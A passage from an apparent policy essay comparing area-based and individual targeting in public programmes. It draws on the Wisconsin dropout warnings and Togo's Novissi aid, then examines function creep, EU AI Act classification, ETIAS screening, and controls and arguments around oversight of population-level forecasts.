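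Research from 2026 makes it harder to state a general rule. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) adds other choices, such as the size of a cash payment and which data to collect. It concludes from studies of German employment services and cash transfers in Ethiopia that the best investment depends on a programme's data, costs and current design. The paper provides software that lets an agency estimate the best investment from its own records. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that very coarse estimates of how much each unit would benefit can still lead to a nearly optimal allocation, so area targeting may not need especially good data.

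Privacy is another common reason for choosing areas. Being on a poverty programme reveals that a person is poor. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) require both area and individual targeting to satisfy a form of *differential privacy*, which limits how much the results can reveal about any one person. In their version, the agency tells each person separately whether they will get help.

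The strictness of the privacy requirement had little effect on which method worked better. Area targeting was still more efficient when budgets were small, data was expensive, average welfare was low, inequality was high and individual welfare was hard to predict. An agency that only wants to keep its list of recipients secret therefore doesn't have to give up individual targeting. But an agency that objects to collecting the records at all still has a reason to give it up, because differential privacy does not prevent the collection.

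### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 variables to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, would graduate from high school on time, and labelled each one low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known.

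The system ranked pupils fairly well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the cut-off for the high-risk label, who were otherwise much alike. They estimated that the label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have made no difference. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores. A weak effect could therefore mean that schools offered little help.

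Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the data. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income, so it gave the same score to all pupils at the same school.

The 11% of pupils with the lowest scores under each model made up a group of about 4,400. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by surroundings. About 1,720 pupils in the first group therefore did not graduate on time, compared with about 1,410 in the second.

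Perdomo and colleagues argue that these 300 or so pupils make no difference to the overall graduation rate. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 4,400 pupils produces 220 more graduates whichever list a school uses. But this assumes that the help works equally well for everyone on both lists. If it instead enables one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate to do so, helping the pupils on the individual list produces about 215 more graduates, and helping those on the other list produces about 176. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, but their confidence interval was so wide that they could easily have missed a difference.

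Targeting schools also allows measures such as smaller classes, which can't be provided to a single pupil. It suits Wisconsin, where five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Its main drawback is that it misses struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the pupils in the test were not on the list based on surroundings, even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

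The individual scores differed by race even among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped white pupils before others at equal risk.

### Cash aid in Togo

Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020 to help people through the COVID-19 lockdowns. It later extended the programme to the rural poor, aiming to pay about 60,000 people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed the method for selecting recipients and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

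The Novissi programme targeted areas first and persons second. It used wealth estimates based on satellite images to identify the poorest cantons. A second model then estimated how poor each mobile phone subscriber was from records of phone use, and the programme gave priority to the poorest.

The researchers surveyed 8,915 subscribers in these cantons and calculated what share of the poorest 29% each method would have reached. The phone model would have reached 47%. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger than cantons, would have reached 39%, and paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have reached 33%. Random selection would have reached 30%. The same percentages give the share of payments going to the poorest group, so out of 60,000 payments, about 28,000 would have gone to them under the phone model and about 23,000 under the prefecture rule.

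This test may overstate the phone model's advantage. The survey did not measure what people consumed, so the researchers estimated poverty from other answers and trained the phone model to predict the same estimate. When they simulated a nationwide programme using measured consumption, the advantage almost disappeared. The phone model reached 50% of the poorest and the canton rule 48%, a gap that could be due to chance. Paying only agricultural workers reached 52%.

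The phone model also became outdated quickly. When the model or phone data was about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poorest was 10% to 14% lower, a loss nearly as large as the model's gain over area targeting. An agency that used the model for years would have to keep paying for new surveys.

Area targeting was not fairer either. When Aiken and colleagues compared each group's share of aid with its share of poverty, the geographic rules produced the largest mismatches. Both area targeting and the phone model would have missed people without phones, because Novissi paid people through their phones. In rural areas, only 33% of women had a phone, compared with 71% of men.

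When researchers tested phone data on a programme for the very poorest households in Afghanistan, it did nearly as well as a survey of household assets. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that the phone model scored 0.68 and the survey 0.73 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Individual data improved the hit rate by about the same proportion in Wisconsin (from 32% to 39%) and rural Togo (from 39% to 47%), even though Wisconsin looks like a case for targeting areas and rural Togo like a case for targeting persons.

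The table shows the share of people selected by each method who were in the target group. For Togo, it uses the better of the two area rules. The fifth column shows how much of the individual model's improvement over random selection is achieved by the area rule alone. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula.

| Programme | Random | By area | By person | Improvement achieved by area alone | Break-even cost, as share of budget |
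|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two wards | 15% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 43% |
| Wisconsin pupils | about 10% | 32% | 39% | 76% | 18% |
| Togo, 100 poorest cantons | 30% | 39% | 47% | 53% | 17% |
| Togo, whole country | 29% | 48% | 50% | 90% | 4% |

The conclusions differ partly because inequality between areas differs. Wisconsin's dropouts are concentrated in a few poor cities, so knowing a pupil's school helps a lot in predicting whether they will drop out. In rural Togo, the government had already selected the 100 poorest cantons, so most of the remaining differences were between people within them. Across the whole country, without that preselection, area targeting did almost as well as the phone model. This fits the result of Shirali and colleagues.

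The studies also count success differently. In Togo, only money that reaches the poorest 29% counts, while in Wisconsin, help counts equally for any pupil who is not almost certain to graduate. By the Togo standard, the 300 pupils missing from Wisconsin's area-based list would be a serious loss. Area targeting in Togo would look better by the Wisconsin standard, because more than half the population lives below the poverty line and a payment to someone just outside the poorest 29% also does a lot of good.

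Neither comparison subtracts the cost of prediction. With the $4 million budget that Aiken and colleagues used in their welfare calculations, the phone model would be worth up to about $680,000 more than the prefecture rule in rural Togo, and at most $160,000 more in the nationwide simulation.

As a compromise, a city could target areas much smaller than wards. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* studies this approach. Smaller areas capture some of the variation that ward averages hide, but a score for a very small area is close to a score for the households in it. The city could also choose wards first and then rank the households within them, as Novissi did, but the high-risk duties would apply again if the ranking decided who was offered rent money.

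## Function creep from population-level to individual use

A city that targets areas instead of households can still later make decisions about households. It keeps the ward totals, street averages and household scores after the budget vote, and staff in other offices may find them useful. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep of this kind as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in a data-processing system's proper activity.

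The definition excludes many changes, such as the budget office extending its forecast to a newly built suburb, because the system still does the same kind of work. But if caseworkers start using the ward figures to decide which tenants to believe, the system's function has changed, even though the software is the same. Koops observes that such a change in kind looks like a small extension of the earlier use.

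The word "imperceptibly" also matters, because function creep happens without public debate. If a council votes in public to pick households by score, it changes the system's purpose, perhaps unwisely, but residents can argue about the change first. Koops regards the term "function creep" partly as a call to have that debate.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues that agencies should expect function creep, which people usually treat as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This is convincing for the eviction model, because the household scores that help rank wards can also rank tenants without any new code. It is less convincing for a forecast built only from ward statistics, which can't rank tenants unless someone adds data about them.

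### Four routes from an area to a person

Outputs about groups can reach individuals in at least four ways, and some are much easier to detect than others:

| Route | Example in the city | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff apply a group indicator to the group's members | The rent-assistance unit gives low priority to applicants from low-scoring streets | A written rule or a line of code |
| An office makes the areas smaller | The budget map goes from wards to streets, then to postcodes | New versions of the map |
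| Someone joins the output to personal records | An analyst adds a "street risk" column to the tenant register | A database query |
| Staff treat a map as grounds for suspicion | A caseworker doubts a tenant's story because the street is red on the map | Usually none |

Removing one household from an area can expose that household's score, even when every published area is fairly large. Suppose one report gives a total of 3.0 predicted court filings for a street's 20 households. A later report leaves out the corner house, which has a new landlord, and gives 2.4 for the other 19. Anyone with both reports can subtract 2.4 from 3.0 and learn that the corner household's score is 0.6, or 60%.

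A join may do no harm for years. When the analyst adds the "street risk" column, it affects no tenant. Two years later, a contractor trains a new model on the register, and the column becomes one of hundreds of inputs to a score for each tenant. By then, the people who knew that the column came from a budget forecast may have left.

When a map makes a caseworker suspicious, no data is transferred. The caseworker may not notice the influence, and the case file will give another reason for the refusal.

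### The overstay example in the draft guidelines

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines give an example of the first route. An AI system uses historical data to calculate how often travellers overstay, by travel route and season. A separate rules engine, which is not AI, applies those rates to named travellers and flags some of them for a second check at the border.

Suppose 40,000 people arrive at an airport in a summer. On one route, 200 of 4,000 passengers overstay, a rate of 5%. On the other routes, 360 of 36,000 do, a rate of 1%. The rules engine flags everyone on a route with a rate above 4%. It therefore flags all 4,000 passengers on the first route, of whom 3,800 will leave on time, and misses 360 of the 560 people who overstay.

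Neither the analytics nor the rules engine is high-risk alone. The analytics produce only aggregate statistics, which are outside the migration entry in Annex III, and the rules engine isn't an AI system. But the European Commission classifies the combination as high-risk if its intended purpose is to assess the risk posed by a natural person. The provider can't use the filter to avoid this classification, because the combined system profiles travellers. The classification would be the same if a single AI system calculated the rates and flagged the passengers.

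This follows from a more general rule in paragraph 75 of the draft. If several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the provider has to classify them as one system. Otherwise a company could avoid the high-risk tier by selling the statistics and the flags as two products.

The example goes further than the rule, because paragraph 75 concerns several *AI* systems and the example has only one. The Commission could answer that a whole system counts as an AI system if one of its components infers, which seems a reasonable reading of the Act's definition. A provider could still contest that reading in court, since the draft isn't binding.

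The case is harder when the two parts have different owners. Suppose a statistics office publishes overstay rates to help plan airport staffing, and three years later a border agency loads them into its rules engine. Under paragraph 76, a component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable, went into service independently and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose. The rates meet the first two conditions, and the statistics office never intended to assess anyone. But the rates now feed directly into decisions about travellers, so they may not meet the third.

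The fairest result would be to treat the border agency, not the statistics office, as the provider of the combined system, because the agency chose to apply the rates to people. The draft does not say who the provider is here. If the agency successfully argued that the statistics were a separate system, only the rules engine would be left, and the AI Act wouldn't apply to it.

### How ETIAS turns group statistics into personal flags

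The EU has written a similar process into law for its European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS. Visitors who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists, will have to apply for a €20 authorisation before they travel. ETIAS is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had no date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a 2026 launch unlikely.

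Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation, in the chapter *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, sets out the steps:

1. EU databases produce statistics on groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying, refusal of entry or refusal of authorisation. National governments and health agencies add evidence of their own.
2. The Commission uses this material to define risks to security or public health and risks of illegal immigration. It must review the specific risks at least every six months.
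3. The ETIAS Central Unit turns the risks into indicators. Each indicator combines data such as age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job.
4. An algorithm compares every application with the indicators. A match sends the application to officials for individual assessment.

According to an explanatory text published by the European Parliament, the analysis linking statistics to indicators should produce sets of characteristics of groups of travellers associated with a risk. Officials then interpret these to identify specific risks. A statistic about a group is thus used to flag a person, much as in the overstay example.

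Unlike a flight route, which groups people by what they are doing, an ETIAS indicator groups them by who they are. Each added characteristic also makes the group smaller, just as moving from wards to postcodes does. An indicator might start with 4,000 travellers of one nationality, then narrow to 300 from one city and 20 in one age range and type of job. If two of those 20 overstayed, the overstay rate is 10%, but two people are very weak evidence for flagging the next applicant who fits the description.

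The Regulation requires indicators to be targeted and proportionate, and the Central Unit may never base them solely on sex or age. The Unit also may not use information that reveals a person's race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or disability, among other things. It must assess each indicator before using it, evaluate it afterwards and consult a Screening Board. But the Regulation allows the use of nationality and city of residence, which together can come close to identifying an ethnic group.

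The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommended defining the indicators so that the system wrongly identifies as few innocent people as possible (EDPS, 2021). In the overstay example, that would mean reducing the 3,800 needless flags. If the border agency flagged only a subgroup of 1,000 passengers on the same route, of whom 10% overstay, the needless flags would fall to 900, but the agency would catch only 100 of the route's 200 overstayers. The recommendation does not specify how many overstayers the Central Unit may miss in order to reduce needless flags.

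The statistics could also create a feedback loop. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants, and 200 applications in each group contain a problem that would justify refusal. Officials examine applications from the flagged group closely and find 160 of the problems, but only 40 in the other group. The flagged group then has a refusal rate of 1.6%, against 0.4%, and at the next six-monthly review this looks like confirmation that the group is riskier. Statistics on overstaying should be less affected, because the EU's border database records entries and exits whether or not the traveller was flagged.

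ETIAS is mostly not an example of function creep in Koops's sense. Article 33 openly defines the screening rules as an algorithm that enables profiling, and legislators approved the rules before anyone used them. The system's reach grew in 2021, when the EU adopted screening rules for visa applicants that are also based on a profiling algorithm. Statewatch's *'Travel intelligence'* explains that the Central Unit, hosted by the EU border agency Frontex, defines the indicators for both groups. Opponents could at least see this expansion coming, because it was made through public legislation.

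The AI Act may do little to regulate ETIAS for several years. An algorithm that only compares a form with fixed indicators may not count as AI. If it does, it may fall under a special regime that the European Commission describes for AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases. Under that regime, components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

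### What the legal checks catch and miss

Besides the rule on combined systems, the AI Act has two main checks on a later change of use. First, a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by describing a system vaguely, because under the Commission's draft a vague description includes feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses. Second, under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk and the change makes the system high-risk.

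Suppose the city had bought its eviction model from a company that sold it only for ward budgets. If the rent-assistance unit starts using it to choose households, the city becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to test and document it. A city that built the model itself is already the provider, so it has to classify the system again.

The 2026 amendments specify the help a new provider can expect. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original company stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one, including by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. The European Parliament and Council also allowed fines for companies that don't cooperate.

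The duty disappears, however, if the original company has clearly barred customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A careful company has good reason to do this, because a clear limit also helps keep its product out of the high-risk tier. The city would then have all the duties of a provider for a model whose workings it can't examine. If authorities enforce the rules, the city will have to give up the household list, which is a good result because nobody tested the model for that purpose. Otherwise, tenants will face decisions based on a system with almost no documentation.

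It is also unclear when a new use counts as a change of purpose. The Act separately recognises *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. One caseworker looking up street averages against instructions is probably misuse, but if the manager adds the averages to the unit's standard procedure, the city has probably changed the purpose. Function creep typically falls between the two, as a habit that spreads through an office without anyone approving it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

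The likely results for the eviction model are:

| What happens | Does the AI Act catch it? |
|---|---|
| The city describes the model as "directing resources", and staff use it to choose households | Yes, because the description covers that use |
| The city loads the model's street averages into software that decides who is eligible for rent money | Probably, as a combined system |
| The city buys a model for ward budgets and makes household selection its official purpose | Yes, and the city becomes the provider |
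| A caseworker glances at the printed map and turns down a tenant | Probably not |
| A clerk averages last year's court cases by street in a spreadsheet, and the city refuses tenants on that basis | No, because nothing in the process is AI |

The tenant in the last row loses the same rent money as the tenant in the second row, but the AI Act's duties on testing and documentation don't cover averages in a spreadsheet, because those duties depend on the technology used. The GDPR can still apply, and its recital 162 counts against using statistical results in decisions about a particular person.

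The city doesn't have to register or assess the ward model, so there may be no record of what it was for. Without one, a tenants' association that suspects a change of purpose would have nothing to compare the new use with. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents created or maintained under the Act, but there may be hardly any for the ward model.

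Older systems could also escape the high-risk rules, because their exemption under Article 111(2) generally lasts until a significant change in *design*. An insurer could argue that a forecasting model from 2026 stays exempt when it starts setting individual premiums in 2029, because the code is the same. The better reading is that the insurer puts a new high-risk system into service when it changes the purpose, but the wording doesn't make this certain. The argument would help the city less, because public authorities face a 2030 deadline.

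### Proven and feared cases

Proving function creep requires showing what the original purpose was and that an organisation later used the output on individuals. Many well-known examples meet only part of this test.

One of the clearest proven cases of function creep predates AI. The United States Census Bureau collected data on every resident in 1940 and promised to keep the answers confidential. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas. The army used them to plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The tables contained no names, so the Bureau could maintain that it had not disclosed anyone's answers.

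In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported archival evidence that the Bureau had gone further and, in 1943, given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A wartime law of 1942 had suspended the confidentiality rule, so the disclosure may well have been legal. The case involves both smaller areas and the release of individual records. The evidence about names took more than 60 years to become public.

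The evidence on crime maps is mixed. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man who ran when police drove into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. The court held that a person's presence in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may consider it as one factor.

That doesn't show that any officer has stopped someone because of a software forecast. The Markup found no difference in arrest rates at PredPol locations between days with and without a prediction, and most of the visits that the Los Angeles inspector general examined lasted less than a minute. An officer who did rely on a forecast might write only "high-crime area" in the stop report. Officers can lawfully go from a forecast map to suspicion of an individual, but how often they have done so is unknown.

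Bristol's Think Family Database expanded from one individual use to others. The city council and its partners first combined records from several public services to identify families for a national support programme. They later used the data to score children's risk of harms such as exploitation, and gave schools access to some of the information. Parents have good reason to question these additions, but because the database described particular families from the start, it provides little evidence about how population-level systems change.

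ITFLOWS, an EU-funded research project, developed a tool to forecast migration to Europe, meant to help aid organisations and local authorities prepare. Critics feared that governments would use such forecasts to keep people out. Stopping boats on a busy route, for example, could do great harm, but it would still be a population-level decision. It would become an individual one if an agency turned a forecast for one country into a risk flag for each traveller from it, though the forecast's existence does not prove that any agency did this.

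Cases of function creep that are feared but not proven can still justify precautions, especially when proof could arrive decades too late, as in the census case. But an agency that cites these cases as proven is easy to rebut, and it may spend its effort on the wrong route from population-level to individual use.

### Controls and how they fail

The city could start with a written list of barred uses. For example, it could forbid staff to use ward totals, street averages or household scores to decide whether a particular household gets money, a visit or an inspection. If the rent-assistance manager asks for the scores next winter, the statistics unit can point to the rule.

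Such a list never covers everything. A manager might use street averages to decide whose calls to answer first, which the rule above doesn't mention. Someone with enough authority can also change the list, as Congress did with census confidentiality. If only the council can change it, and only by a public vote, any change will at least be visible.

A *minimum group size* prevents staff from publishing or sharing figures for very small areas. With a minimum of 50 households, the city could release averages for most streets but not for a postcode of 15. It would also have to compare each new table with earlier ones to prevent the kind of subtraction that exposed the corner house. It could require any two overlapping areas to differ by at least 50 households, though someone with three or more tables might still be able to isolate a smaller group. The minimum also does not stop an official from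 applying the average of a large ward to one tenant.

*Restricted joins* are meant to keep area figures and personal records apart. The statistics unit could store household scores under random codes, keep the key to those codes elsewhere and require two people to approve any linking of the two. Deleting the scores once the ward totals are ready would be even safer. A manager who wanted a household list would then have to ask for a new run of the model, which is much harder to do quietly than copying a file.

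Deleting the household scores could prevent an auditor from checking whether the model misses more tenants in one ethnic group than in another. The city could give the auditor a sealed copy with a fixed deletion date. But no technical restriction can stop a caseworker who has a list of street averages from matching them to tenants, because every tenant's file contains an address and the lookup takes seconds.

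*Access logs* record who opened or exported the data. In the eviction example, the statistics unit should need the household scores only around budget time. If the log shows 300 searches by address in January, the city should ask why. But a log is useful only if someone outside the unit reads it, and it doesn't record how people use an exported file or a map on an office wall.

The city has to examine decisions to detect the map's effect. Suppose the rent-assistance unit normally refuses 20% of applications. After the map goes up, it refuses 16 of 50 applications from a red street, instead of the expected 10. If the true rate were still 20%, 16 or more refusals would occur about 3% of the time, so the city has good reason to reread the 16 files.

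The result isn't proof, since applicants from that street may have had weaker cases this year. If the city ran the same test on ten streets, it would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. The test can also miss a small effect, and it needs more applications than many streets will produce. Still, it is the only control here that can reveal suspicion that leaves no trace in the data.

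A *dated review* requires the city to re-examine the system even if nobody has complained. The six-monthly review in ETIAS is a useful precedent, but it covers only which risks the indicators should reflect, so officials could complete every review without asking whether the system should flag individuals at all. The city's review should instead begin with how each office now uses the output.

Reviews also tend to slip when staff are busy. The city could make permission to use the model expire each year on the day of the budget vote, so that a missed review stops the system. But an office that can't divide the fund without the model will press for a quick approval, so the city should keep a simple fallback, such as an equal split between wards.

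Between reviews, certain events should force the city to classify the system again:

- an office that hasn't used the output before asks for it;
- someone wants figures for smaller areas;
- the output appears in a person's file or on the screen where staff handle cases;
- another system starts using the output as an input.

In each case, someone outside the office should classify the new use before it begins. The request for household scores next winter would meet the first condition, and the analyst's "street risk" column would meet the third.

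The reviewer should compare each change with the use the council originally approved. If the reviewer compares it only with the last version, the city could move from wards to streets, then postcodes, then single buildings, and treat every step as a minor update. The main weakness of these triggers is that somebody must report the event, and the manager who wants the list has the least reason to do so. The city can automate part of this by having the database block new users and new joins until the reviewer approves them, but that won't stop a caseworker from acting on their memory of which streets were red.

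## Arguments for and against lighter oversight

Even if these controls work and the city's ward totals never influence how an official treats a particular tenant, the city still divides €1.4 million using a model that the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test. An office that ranks households for the same help has to test, document and register its model and oversee its use. The main arguments for and against this difference don't all concern the same duties, so an argument can justify dropping one duty but not the others.

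### No named person and less personal data

The European Commission leaves most crime maps and migration forecasts out of the strict tiers because they don't assess an identifiable person. There is a good moral argument for this. An official who refuses, inspects or detains someone because of a score owes that person an explanation of why they were singled out. A city that splits a fund between wards owes no one such an explanation, because it hasn't judged anyone's honesty or prospects.

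This is a good reason to reserve some duties for individual decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, for example, lets people demand an explanation of certain harmful decisions based on a high-risk system's output. A city could explain its ward budget to the public, but it would have nothing to tell a tenant about their own case. The argument doesn't apply to testing, though, and it doesn't mean that the harm from a population-level decision will be mild, since the flight quarantine confined 180 people without singling out any of them.

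Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts a related argument, that analysing places generally intrudes less on people's control over their data. But the city's ward totals require the same sensitive records as the household list, so a city that wants lighter oversight for this reason should have to show what data its model uses.

Even a system without personal data can contribute to discrimination. In its reply to the European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), the digital-rights organisation Access Now gives the example of PRECOBS, a burglary forecast that Bavarian police stopped using in 2021. PRECOBS collected no personal data and marked only areas, but Access Now argues that police checks in those areas can still discriminate because officers choose whom to stop. The reply gives no figures on stops, so it doesn't show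 how large this risk was.

### Faults of individual prediction

Another defense of the difference is that individual prediction deserves unusually strict treatment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. It argues that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify each one before using it.

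The researchers identify seven flaws and look for them in eight systems, including tools for pre-trial release, child-welfare investigations and hiring. They report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They define partial evidence broadly, including evidence from similar systems and their own reasoning.

PredPol falls outside their definition because it directs patrols to areas. Wang and colleagues stress that this doesn't make an excluded system legitimate. They don't test the seven flaws on population-level systems, but most of them would also affect the ward budget:

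| Flaw | Does it affect the ward budget? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes. Money may prevent few evictions in the ward that has the most |
| The data measure something other than the real goal | Yes. Court filings leave out 40 evictions in the south |
| The training data don't match the conditions of use | Yes. Old records may mislead after a change in rent law |
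| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Much less, because individual surprises partly cancel out |
| Accuracy differs between groups | Yes, and between wards |
| People can't effectively contest the results | Yes. Residents don't even receive a decision |
| People change their behaviour to get a better result | Less. One household can barely change a ward's total |

The fourth row contains a real argument for treating the two uses differently. Suppose each of 1,000 households has a 10% chance of facing an eviction case, independently of the others. No model can say which households it will be, but the ward's total will fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of years. A forecast that is useless for choosing households can therefore be good enough for dividing a budget. (If a large factory might close, the households' risks are no longer independent and the total is much harder to predict.)

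Measurement errors don't cancel out in this way. Wang and colleagues say that a mismatch between the data and the real goal can matter far more when a system deals with individuals than with aggregates. The south ward is a counterexample, because such a mismatch costs it €222,000.

Their boundary is also questionable in one case. They imagine a college that ranks high schools by how well their pupils will probably do and then admits students from certain schools, which they don't consider a decision about individuals. But an applicant from a low-ranked school loses a place because of a group indicator, much as border guards might stop a traveller because of a route's overstay rate. This is an individual decision under the five questions used earlier to classify systems.

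### Elected councils and scarce reviewers

The democratic argument for lighter oversight long predates AI. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without giving the owners a hearing. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a measure applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct say, and are protected instead by their power over those who make the rules. Seven years earlier, the court had required a hearing for a small number of Denver owners who had to pay for paving a street, because the charge depended on each owner's circumstances.

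On this view, the council should decide how to split the ward budget. Tenants who dislike the split can vote the councillors out, and an outside regulator should not replace the council's priorities with its own.

But the Denver increase was public and applied the same percentage to everyone. Councillors who receive a table of ward totals can't see the evictions it omits, and voters in the north benefit from the error. Some affected people, such as those whose rescue depends on a forecast of sea crossings, can't vote. The argument is convincing only if the council sees the data, its known gaps and the previous split, and if the people who stand to lose can vote. It therefore supports leaving the choice of priorities to the council, but only with more disclosure than the AI Act requires.

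A more practical argument for lighter oversight is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose an authority has 1,200 staff hours a year for reviews, and each full review takes 40 hours. Reviewing its 20 systems for individual decisions takes 800 hours, but fully reviewing its 300 forecasts would take 12,000 hours. Companies that sell forecasting software have an obvious interest in making this argument, because high-risk duties would raise the price of products that are mostly harmless.

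The authority can't fully review every forecast, but it could screen all 300 for half an hour each, which would take 150 hours. The remaining 250 hours would be enough for full reviews of the six forecasts with the most at stake. Limited time is therefore a poor reason to exempt every forecast before anyone has looked at it.

### Large errors and missing appeals

Access Now wants the high-risk list to include migration forecasts because they influence how governments allocate resources. If a forecast is wrong, a country may be unprepared and people may be unable to get protection. For example, if a government opened 4,000 reception places because of a forecast and 6,000 people arrived, 2,000 would have nowhere to sleep, even though no official had turned any of them away.

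The number of people affected doesn't distinguish population-level decisions from individual ones, because a system that scores individuals can also affect very many people. Tools like the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied covered about 200 million people. A mistake in a population-level decision is therefore more fairly compared with a system that makes the same kind of mistake about every applicant than with a caseworker's mistake about one.

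If a faulty population-level forecast can hurt as many people as a faulty individual score, finding the fault before use matters equally in both cases. This supports equal duties to test and document both.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives two reasons why people often fail to challenge harmful AI even when they have a right to. They may not know that a system harmed them (the "knowledge gap problem"), or a challenge may cost more than they lost (the "threshold problem"). Both problems would affect tenants in the south ward, where the shortfall comes to about €2,780 for each household that will lose its home. A tenant would need eviction data from the whole city to prove the shortfall.

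Giving those tenants the same right of appeal as a rejected applicant wouldn't help much. A caseworker can reverse one refusal, but the city can't correct one tenant's share without reopening the whole split.

Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which can protect a river without requiring an individual to prove injury. The EU requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects and lets the public comment before a decision is made. An independent agency publishes data on the state of the environment. Members of the public can request information and challenge certain decisions in court without showing that they suffered harm themselves.

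A similar rule for the ward budget would let a tenants' association see the assessment, object to it and sue if the city skipped it. This could be more demanding than oversight of individual decisions. Smuha acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because damage to something like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. A shortfall in a ward's budget is easier to measure than either, once someone has counted the missing evictions.

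Smuha also criticised the 2021 proposal for the AI Act because it gave citizens no right to complain to the supervisory authority. Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone report a suspected breach. But tenants in the south would gain little from this, because the ward model is in the lowest tier and the city has few duties to breach.

### Harm to groups and society

Privacy law usually focuses on whether someone can identify a person. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, Floridi argues that this is too narrow, because most people are not valuable targets on their own but are vulnerable as members of a group. Someone can still use anonymised data to find and target the group. If the city published its street averages, for instance, landlords could refuse to let homes on the worst-scoring streets without knowing who lived there.

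*Big Data and Large Numbers of People* goes further and argues that a group can hold a right to privacy as a group, just as a nation holds the right to self-determination. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), a collection by several scholars, considers, among other questions, whether groups have such a right and whether they should.

It is unclear who would exercise the right. A nation can act through its government and a tenants' association through its members and chair, but the southern tenants whose evictions never reach court may not know one another, or know that the model treats them differently. The research coalition Data-Pop Alliance warns that an organisation can discriminate against a group without the group, or even the data analysts, knowing. It also accepts that group privacy has its own complications. A right that the group must assert is of little use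 if nobody knows the group exists, so a duty on the city to look for affected groups would protect them better.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) objects to relying on individual rights for a different reason. Technology companies collect data about one person largely to learn about other people with similar characteristics, and the city's model does the same. Suppose tenants in the north tended to miss electricity payments shortly before their landlords went to court. The model would learn this pattern and raise the score of a southern tenant with an unpaid electricity bill. Even if every northern tenant had agreed to share their records, the southern tenant would have had no say in what the city learned from those records.

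Viljoen concludes that individual rights can't represent interests that people have as a population, and calls for democratic institutions to govern data. That would suit a city better than asking each resident for consent, since a council or a panel of tenants could decide whether to use electricity bills and for which purposes.

But neither theory draws its line between individual and population-level decisions. Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals, harm to a collection of individuals, and harm to society as a whole. Biased facial recognition can cause all three. It can lead police to wrongly suspect one person or many people of colour, and it can damage everyone's interest in living in an equal society. The systems in Smuha's other main examples, voter manipulation and AI that assists officials and courts, can also act on individuals. Viljoen's argument applies to the household list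 at least as much as to the ward budget.

Both theories are therefore good arguments for adding public oversight to either kind of system, but they don't show that a ward budget needs every duty that applies to the household list.

### Positions on the EU's high-risk list

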